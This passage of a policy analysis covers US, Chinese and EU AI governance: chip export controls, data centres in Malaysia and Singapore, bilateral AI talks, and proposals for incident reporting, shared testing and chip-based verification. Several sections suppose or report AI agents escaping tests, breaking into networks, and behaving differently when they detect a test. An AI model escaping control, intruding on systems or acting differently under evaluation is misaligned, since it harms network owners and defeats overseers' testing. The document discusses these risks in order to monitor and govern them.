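Trump and Xi settled the export ban as part of their October truce, without Dutch participation. China began to exempt shipments for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. The court did not reinstate the chief executive, so Wingtech did not regain control, and the European and Chinese halves of the company continued to argue over supplies.

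China's export ban came close to the textbook definition of coercion because it pressured an EU member state to withdraw a particular act. But the EU's procedure allows about six months before negotiations begin, and carmakers were running short of supplies within three weeks.

### Minerals, chips and market access as leverage

China has won the fastest concessions by restricting mineral exports. Factories keep small stocks of magnets, and China earns little from the metals compared with the damage a shortage does. In 2025 the US gave up its limits on design software and suspended its rule on subsidiaries, while the Dutch suspended their order against Nexperia under similar pressure from a Chinese ban on exports of cheap chips. China has since used export controls against others, and in January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use goods to Japan's military, according to a review of Chinese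 export controls by the law firm Han Kun.

Yet China has not won the concessions it wants most. The US still withholds Nvidia's best chips, the Netherlands still withholds extreme ultraviolet machines, and BIS issued its data-centre rule during the truce. Washington has traded away recent additions to its chip controls but kept the older core controls. China also paused its October controls, but it gave up less because the most ambitious part had not yet taken effect.

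Governments have had more success using access to their markets to raise money than to change one another's laws. American tariffs led Europe to promise purchases, but the Commission kept fining American platforms. European rules bind companies that want customers in Europe, but they give the EU no quick way to hurt a government that withholds magnets or chips. The EU could threaten American technology companies' very large European sales, but 15 governments would have to accept the retaliation that followed.

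China's mineral controls may also weaken sooner than US chip controls. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in the American miner MP Materials, which planned to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will not catch up with Nvidia before 2030.

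## How do countries between the three powers choose?

Most governments outside the three powers take something from each of them. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. In a statement dated the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule that now requires a licence to send Singapore advanced chips. The rule also covers Indonesia and Brazil, which had helped to found WAICO four months earlier. Brazil's deputies were still debating a European-style AI bill at the time.

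Signing the American declaration did not exempt anyone from licensing. The November rule also restored older licence requirements for two country groups, D:1 and D:4, as Morrison Foerster notes. These groups include Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Three of the declaration's ten signatories (Singapore, Qatar and the UAE) therefore still need American permission to buy advanced chips. India also signed but is in neither group, so its companies can usually buy them without a licence.

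### What Washington offers

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which helps groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Each package must include chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The US government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. The companies must still obey export controls, so a package for Indonesia could receive a US loan but still lack an export licence.

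The department opened the programme that October by asking companies how it should work. In February 2026, at an AI summit in Delhi, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios announced a scheme to include partner countries' own companies in American packages. He also announced a Tech Corps, which would send volunteers abroad as trainers through the Peace Corps. China runs similar training courses, but foreign officials travel to China to attend them.

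The largest American offers have gone to the Gulf. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. The White House said the UAE promised in return to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

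The approvals have been much smaller than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they meet security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance is about a third of its reported share for a single year. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts including cooling, 35,000 would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the capacity of the five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi. In the same month, Humain and Nvidia spoke of up to 600,000 chips over three years, 17 times what Humain had permission to buy.

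Microsoft has published one of the few figures for chips delivered. By November 2025 it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s into the UAE and had licences for another 60,400. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of an H100's, so these figures are equivalent to about 6,800 H100s delivered and another 19,000 licensed. Microsoft received its new licences two months before G42 did, which fits the preference for American operators in the November 2026 rule.

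### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Companies book purchases there and have the chips delivered elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong thinks Singapore can manage the rule's effect on that trade, and his government worries more about the small share of chips that local companies and data centres use.

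Wong responded to Washington by saying that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but can help with American inspections and will take "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to evade the controls. When BIS reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). A government that lets inspectors in may therefore get more chips for its companies, which would be reason enough for Wong's offer.

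The US seems to have welcomed the offer. On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, praised Singapore's cooperation on export rules, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Garekar reports in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (2026) that the US now sees the country as a benchmark for trusted data centres. However, the US still classes Singapore as a higher-than-normal diversion risk. Helberg's praise doesn't commit his department to anything, so the number of licences BIS grants will be a better measure of trust.

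Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained in turn that American investigators did little to help with its chip inquiries despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Teo instead emphasised the wider relationship. OpenAI opened an applied AI laboratory in Singapore in May 2026, and Anthropic opened an office in October and agreed to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI safety bodies. "We will work with them to expand their footprint," she said.

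Singapore governs AI mainly through voluntary frameworks and testing tools instead of a general AI law. Teo also cited a joint call with Norway and Finland for practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents. Singapore still holds a regular digital policy dialogue with China and has built its national language model on Alibaba's Qwen.

Malaysia has more to lose, because it hosts the data centres. They have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS announced the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply with it and that the rules would give investors "clear direction". But he would not accuse anyone of smuggling without shipping records, and said Malaysia had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally.

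Malaysian officials may not have known about the chips held by Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the American smuggling inquiry, and its Malaysian affiliate. Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, but customs officers can hardly enforce that rule on chips whose arrival nobody recorded. The trade ministry said on 13 November that it had never cleared either company. It also said it was checking with customs whether their chips had left the country (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)).

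On 1 December Johari asked the US for a list of importers. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). By then the US had blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates, and Malaysia had told all 117 of its approved data centre projects not to host or do business with them. Johari's request also shifts some of the blame, since Nvidia and BIS are better placed than Malaysian customs to know who bought which chips.

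The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its chip trade with the US, but would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing and making chips in Malaysia. China is also involved in Malaysia's AI sector through diplomacy. A China-ASEAN centre for applying AI has opened offices in Malaysia, Vietnam and Laos and supported more than 30 cross-border projects, according to China Daily's *AI seen as new frontier for win-win cooperation* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in making the centre look active, and it does not give the size of the projects.

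### Indonesia and Brazil

President Prabowo Subianto often says that for Indonesia a thousand friends are too few and one enemy is too many. Indonesia joined BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, in January 2025. It then founded WAICO with China and others, while its companies continued to buy from Nvidia. Its government has worked on a national AI roadmap and ethical rules, a lighter approach than the EU's.

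One Indonesian deal shows why BIS wrote the new rule. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, a telecoms company, had bought servers with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai AI company would use them. This was legal at the time. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, the servers provide roughly 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold. Indosat would now need a licence to keep serving that customer on the same scale.

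TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre in Ceará, Brazil. Its parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, so the control on computing for Chinese companies could apply. The exemption for recommender systems might cover the software that chooses TikTok's videos, but not a chatbot running on the same chips. Even for the video software, a supplier would apparently still need the separate licence for sending chips to Brazil.

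Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a BRICS meeting in July 2025 that AI should not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. His concern about privilege fits WAICO, and his concern about manipulation fits the EU-style bill.

### The UAE, India and Kazakhstan

The UAE has come closest to choosing a side, though only in advanced computing. Its AI company G42 used to work closely with Chinese suppliers, but in December 2023 the chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 began removing Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so this was not purely a private decision. But the UAE also joined BRICS in January 2024, and Huawei still supplies its mobile networks.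 The UAE has AI strategies and an AI charter, but no general AI law like the EU's.

India buys its own computing capacity and rents it out at subsidised prices. By late 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission had made about 38,000 AI processors available to start-ups and researchers. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. It decided against a separate AI law for now, and one of the principles in its 2025 guidelines is "Innovation over Restraint". India has barred many Chinese apps since a deadly border clash in 2020. Even so, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in January 2025 that the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Because the models are open-weight, India could use them without sending data to China.

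Of the seven countries here, Kazakhstan has taken up the three powers' offers most evenly. It borders both Russia and China and calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning it seeks good relations with several powers. Its government opened a supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips in 2025. That November, during a presidential visit to Washington, it agreed to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia technology. Within two weeks it also signed an AI law with European categories, and the following July it joined WAICO.

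| | Buys or hosts | Signs | Legislates | US licence to receive advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Nvidia chips, American AI laboratories, a model based on Qwen | San Francisco Declaration, digital dialogue with China | Mostly voluntary frameworks | Yes |
| Malaysia | 117 approved data centre projects, Chinese investment | Trade agreement with the US, 31 documents with China in 2025 | Permits for exporting AI chips | Yes |
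| Indonesia | Nvidia chips, some for Chinese tenants | WAICO | AI roadmap and ethical rules | Yes |
| Brazil | A planned TikTok data centre | WAICO | EU-style bill, not yet passed | Yes |
| UAE | Nvidia chips, Huawei mobile networks | San Francisco Declaration, AI partnership with the US | No general AI law | Yes |
| India | About 38,000 subsidised processors, DeepSeek on local servers | San Francisco Declaration | Guidelines, no separate AI law | No |
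| Kazakhstan | Nvidia chips | WAICO | AI law with European categories | Yes |

The exemption for American-owned companies applies in the first four countries.

### One data centre under four sets of rules

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a developer based in Shenzhen. The developer uses them to train a chatbot and then run it for users in Germany. The rented computing power is:

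1,000 × 15,824 = 15,824,000 TPP

That is above the American threshold of 12,000,000. The table gives the likely result under each set of rules.

| Question | Answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Does sending the chips to Malaysia need a US licence? | Yes, because the buyer has no American parent | Clear for new shipments |
| Does using them for the Shenzhen developer need one? | Yes, because the total is above the threshold | Clear if the supplier knows; **uncertain** how BIS would act on chips delivered earlier |
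| Who has duties under the AI Act? | The developer, as provider of both the model and the chatbot | Clear |
| Do the extra duties for systemic risk apply? | Only above 10^25 training operations, or if the Commission designates the model | **Uncertain** without the full training record |
| Does the data centre have duties under the AI Act? | Probably not | **Somewhat uncertain** |
| Does moving the model to Malaysia need a Chinese licence? | Only if the draft controls cover the model | **Uncertain** |
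| Does answering German users need one? | No, because they receive a service | Likely, but the rules are a draft |
| What would WAICO add? | No permission that replaces the others, but perhaps an easier Chinese licence | **Uncertain** |

Timing matters most under the American rule. If the data centre orders the chips now, its supplier needs a licence before shipping them, and BIS could presumably consider the destination and the tenant together. If the chips have been in Malaysia since 2025 for local customers, giving them to the Shenzhen developer is a change of use that needs a licence. If the developer was already renting them before 19 November 2026, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

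The operator could also rent out fewer chips. With 758 H100s the total is 11,994,592 TPP, just below the limit, and one more chip would exceed it. But the rule seems to count all Chinese customers together, so an operator that rented 500 chips to the Shenzhen developer and 300 to a bank in Beijing would be over the limit, even though neither rental would exceed it alone.

Under the AI Act, the developer has the ordinary duties of a foreign model provider, or fewer if it releases the model under a free, open-source licence. It must also make sure users know they are talking to a machine. With 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, training would pass 10^23 operations, the Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model, in about three days. Reaching 10^25 would take about 290 days, though a developer that trained partly on other chips could get there sooner.

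The Act gives no role to a company that only rents out hardware, so the data centre probably has no duties. It would have duties if it sold the chatbot under its own name. The Act could also affect it through its contract, because the provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model's physical infrastructure, which here is a building in Malaysia. A German company that uses the chatbot for work is a deployer, but a German using it at home has no duties.

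The amount of computing used to train this model would probably not bring it under China's draft controls. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would take eight years to reach the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations. The model could still qualify under one of the draft's other tests, for example if it learned from "important data". In that case, it is harder to say whether the controls would apply to training in Malaysia, because the code and know-how behind the model would leave China but the finished model would never have been there. The automatic licences for companies that run their own data centres abroad may not cover a rented one.

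If Malaysia joined WAICO, the developer might benefit from the easier exports that China's commerce ministry promises for cooperation among members. BIS and the European Commission would have no reason to treat the project differently.

The developer can comply with the European and Chinese rules at the same time, mostly through paperwork. BIS has discretion over the American licence, and a refusal would end the arrangement even if every other document was in order.

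### Must states pick a side?

All seven countries combine offers from rival powers, which is evidence against the idea that they have to choose. However, the sample is biased toward countries that several powers compete for. These countries also often gave up little by combining offers, as when Indonesia joined WAICO and Singapore signed a declaration that leaves export policy to each country. A country buying large numbers of advanced chips from both the US and China would be stronger evidence, but Huawei has too few to sell for any country to do this.

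BIS said it singled out these countries because of the risk of diversion. Concern about data centres and transshipment explains most of the list better than diplomatic loyalty does. The list includes Indonesia and Brazil, which belong to WAICO, but also Singapore, which had just signed the American declaration.

Countries find it harder to work with several powers when two of them make demands on the same equipment. A ministry can sign declarations with two powers, but a Malaysian operator can't give 1,000 H100s to a Chinese tenant and count on more chips from Nvidia unless BIS agrees. The operator can still take smaller Chinese tenants, so the rule limits this mix of customers without forbidding it. Product rules cause less trouble because the EU does not ask Kazakhstan or Singapore to stop buying from anyone.

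Using both American and Chinese suppliers becomes impossible when one demands exclusivity, as G42 found. G42 accepted because it wanted American chips more than Chinese partners and could afford to replace its equipment. A poorer country with Huawei networks and no prospect of getting 35,000 GB300 chips would have much less reason to accept, and Washington would have less reason to demand exclusivity from it.

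China also objects when a partner leans too far towards the US. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement in which it promised to cooperate on US export controls and, in some cases, to match US security restrictions on other countries. The following month China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had "grave concerns". In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against many of Trump's tariffs, which put the deal in doubt, so Malaysia never had to choose between the two powers.

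The next conflict could come from Anwar's refusal to shut out Chinese investors. BIS currently asks who uses the chips in a data centre. If it also began to ask who had invested in a neighbouring factory, Malaysia would have to risk either its access to Nvidia's chips or some of its Chinese investment. On 6 December Anwar called the American restrictions quite worrying but under control for now, and two of his ministers are assessing their impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

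## Are Washington, Brussels and Beijing moving towards common rules?

The United States, the EU and China have no common rules, so a data centre in Malaysia can face all three sets at once. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, and the EU wants a worldwide pact. But the three have not signed any document that sets requirements for AI developers.

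### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as a pillar of the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the US saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese delegation also protested against American restrictions on China's AI. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

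In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence, which makes it the firmest common text so far, although it is not binding. It is also narrow, because either country can still use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders. The US had already announced a similar policy for its own forces in 2022.

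The Trump administration let the talks lapse. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who had urged the incoming team to continue them but found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's powerful new model Mythos alarmed both governments. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

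According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York on 20 September that included AI. Four days later, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, as reported in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His summit with Xi that week still produced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

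### What is in writing and what officials added

Washington and Beijing published separate accounts of the September agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet again "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says they "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue that would meet again "in November 2026". Both mention a channel for incidents.

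The differences are small, but Washington and Beijing did not even agree on a name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Beijing said it "respects" the American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but kept writing "AI".

Almost everything more specific comes from American officials speaking aloud:

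| | American text | Chinese text | Officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | None needed to understand the pledge |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" | Bessent, in November: exchanges on testing models before release |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A digest of a Trump television interview | Xi's call to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control | Trump: "minimum guardrails"; Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

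Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

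The next day, Bessent described the military understanding in two ways that do not quite match. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Suppose a ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile automatically after an officer has switched them on. The first version might forbid this because the software decides when to fire, but the second would allow it. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, since an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program gave an order.

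### The incident channel

The channel for AI incidents is the most practical result so far. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For example, if an American laboratory's agent broke out of a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, a quick warning could persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident rather than an attack.

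But Washington and Beijing have not said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what happens after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to alert each other. The US and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear accidents, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. AI has no equally obvious threshold, because a harmless test and a serious intrusion can begin in the same way.

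A hotline's usefulness also depends on who staffs it and whether they answer. Treasury and trade officials have led the AI talks, but an intrusion into a military network would concern the armed forces, which are still working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

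A government could also abuse the channel by passing off a spying operation as a runaway model, so the other side would need evidence, such as the laboratory's records of the test, before believing the explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that the leaders' approval will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn.

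### Why the talks survived the chip rule

BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Supporters of the controls can argue that this pressure gives Washington leverage. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be AI talks if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world".

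The evidence for this view is thin. Leverage works when one side offers to relax the pressure in return for something, and neither government has announced such an offer on AI safety. So far China has agreed only to talk, which it wanted anyway. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators reverse Bessent's explanation, saying Washington asked for the talks because it fears that Beijing is gaining the upper hand. Each side has a reason to present the other as the one that needs the talks.

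Others think the controls destroy trust. A commentary published by Tsinghua University warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments match their policies to their stated aims. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has warned that distrust could hinder progress and said cooperation might start with technical information that reveals little. China's protest in Geneva supports this view. But Xi did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting, and China extended a pause in its own mineral controls five days later. The chip rule therefore did not stop the talks, though it may have made Chinese officials less willing to share anything useful.

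It is also possible that AI safety talks and chip controls are proceeding independently. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and China's list of September outcomes has separate entries for trade and AI. Yet the same people handle both. On the American side, Bessent leads the AI talks and his department helped direct the chip rule. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had expected the first talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return, but *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they took place within the trade consultations. A Fudan University analysis concluded after the May summit that this arrangement would pull the dialogue towards export controls.

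The talks and the controls could most likely advance together because the talks have required little of either side. The two governments can agree that China will send warnings to the US without China giving up any chips or the US granting any licences. That would change if they began discussing data centre inspections or the sharing of unreleased models. Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the issues the governments still have to settle.

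### Treaties and UN bodies

A binding treaty on AI exists, but it does not cover this rivalry. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under Biden, signed it on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. The parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures.

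The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available to users. Its parties supervise one another through reports and meetings, with no court or fines to enforce it. A developer could therefore see little change even in a country that has ratified it. Trump's hostility to global rules makes American ratification unlikely.

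All three powers' governments are represented in the United Nations, but its AI bodies can only advise and discuss. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research and may not tell governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's first report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together the UN's 193 members in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Neither body covers military AI, so they could not examine the Shenzhen pledge even with stronger mandates.

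China says it prefers to govern AI through the UN. When asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the UN the "main channel" and the bilateral dialogue one of several others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position wins China support among countries that the bilateral talks leave out. It also commits Beijing to little as long as the UN bodies cannot make binding rules.

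### The EU's push for a global pact

The EU renewed its campaign for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Brussels hopes a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and will probably happen again.

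Congress can give Brussels only limited help. It could pass a law with obligations similar to the EU's, but Trump could veto it. The president also negotiates treaties, which need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The G7 and G20 work by consensus, and China does not belong to the G7. The US chairs the G20 in 2026 and the G7 in 2027, so Trump's officials will help set the agenda in two of Virkkunen's three forums.

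Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to back it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the US, China and the EU. It monitors risks, recommends rules and reviews how members apply them, but it cannot force anyone to comply. A similar board for AI could start without a treaty, which would suit an American president who dislikes binding rules. It would still need regulators who know what happens inside AI laboratories, which few countries have.

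Trump's opposition to strong regulation is the most immediate obstacle. According to BigGo Finance, he said in Shenzhen, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI," and added that he would not allow them. He spoke of guardrails the same day. The two statements are compatible if he accepts warnings and voluntary tests but rejects limits on what companies may build. That position would rule out much of the EU's approach, though perhaps not an incident channel.

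Xi Jinping has expressed more support for common rules. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. In Washington that September, he told Trump that their countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", ChinaTechNews.com reports.

Neither these remarks nor his call in Shenzhen for human control of AI commits China to slowing down. Shortly before the September summit, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering meant to help the US, and Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China. That rhetoric had cooled by the time the two presidents met, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

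### What a common minimum could contain

Incident reports would be the easiest place to start, because all three powers already have something to build on. The EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline of five days, and California's law sets one of 15. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Companies could use a common form to report which model was involved, which systems it reached, whether it was still active and how to stop it. They could leave out the details of the security flaw until someone had fixed it.

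However, a report is reliable only if the company or government that files it is honest. Victims could provide a partial check. If a Brazilian bank reported an intrusion by a Chinese AI agent and no Chinese report followed, other governments would know to ask questions. But if an agent escaped without causing visible damage, only the laboratory could report it.

**Shared tests** would show more about a model before something goes wrong. The powers would have to agree on the number of attempts as well as the questions, because a rare failure is easy to miss:

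chance of missing a failure = (1 − failure rate)^(number of attempts)

If a model tries to escape in one run out of 1,000, a test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. With 3,000 runs the chance falls to 5%. (This assumes that the runs are independent and that the model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is in a test, which it may not.)

Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Each government could then test its own companies' models without sharing them, but the results for closed models would be hard to verify. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model, and the US government published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing Beijing's help. China cannot do the same with an American model that its developer keeps private. Sharing tests for biological weapons would also be difficult, because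 an adversary may learn something from the questions.

**Chip-based verification** would address a different danger, a large training run that a government or company hides. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps records that let inspectors confirm how it trained the model in the snapshot.
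3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.

If the saved snapshots and records are reliable, inspectors could monitor a very large stock of chips by checking a few hundred at random. Suppose a country declares one million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. By the formula above, inspectors who pick 300 chips at random have a 5% chance of missing all of those involved.

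The third step is the hardest, and American chip controls both help and hinder it. BIS's licensing already gives Washington records of many sales, which inspectors could use. But the controls have also created a black market whose buyers have strong reasons to hide their chips. China's smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four and a half days if they were all in one network and ran at 40% of their top speed. They are scattered among many owners, so the real danger is much smaller. Still, China could not declare its full stock without admitting to large-scale smuggling, and owners would be unlikely to come forward unless Washington promised not to punish them.

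Both sides would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The regulators would be at least as suspicious of a chip that saved information for foreign inspectors, and American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Chip checks would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while laboratories were testing models they had openly trained.

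### What each power would have to give up

| | What it could contribute | What it would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip sales records, the leading laboratories' testing methods | Some secrecy about unreleased models, its refusal of outside rules |
| EU | Reporting duties, legal power to examine models | Its hope that others will adopt most of the AI Act |
| China | A draft control on models above 10^26 operations, influence among WAICO's members | Secrecy about smuggled and military chips |

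Washington, Brussels and Beijing could in theory agree on a shared computing threshold. California's law and China's draft export controls both use 10^26 operations, though for different purposes, and the EU already covers everything above 10^25. If the three powers adopted the higher figure as a common minimum, the EU could keep its stricter rule at home. But it would have to accept a minimum that didn't cover hiring software or fundamental rights, which are central to the AI Act.

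The AI Act would also require the Commission to reach an agreement with Beijing that adequately protects companies' confidential information before sharing it. Anthropic would probably object to sending the Chinese government a report on how its model broke into a network, and reasonably so, because the report could help someone repeat the attack.

Outside inspection would be a larger concession for the US than incident reports, because foreigners could examine the laboratories that give the country its lead. China would have to reconcile inspection with its emphasis on sovereignty. Both countries already let international inspectors into chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects trade secrets during visits. However, both consider AI essential to their futures, which neither believed about chemical weapons.

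Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. At that meeting, they could make the incident channel usable by naming the offices that will answer it and publishing an agreed definition of an incident, neither of which requires a treaty or new technology.
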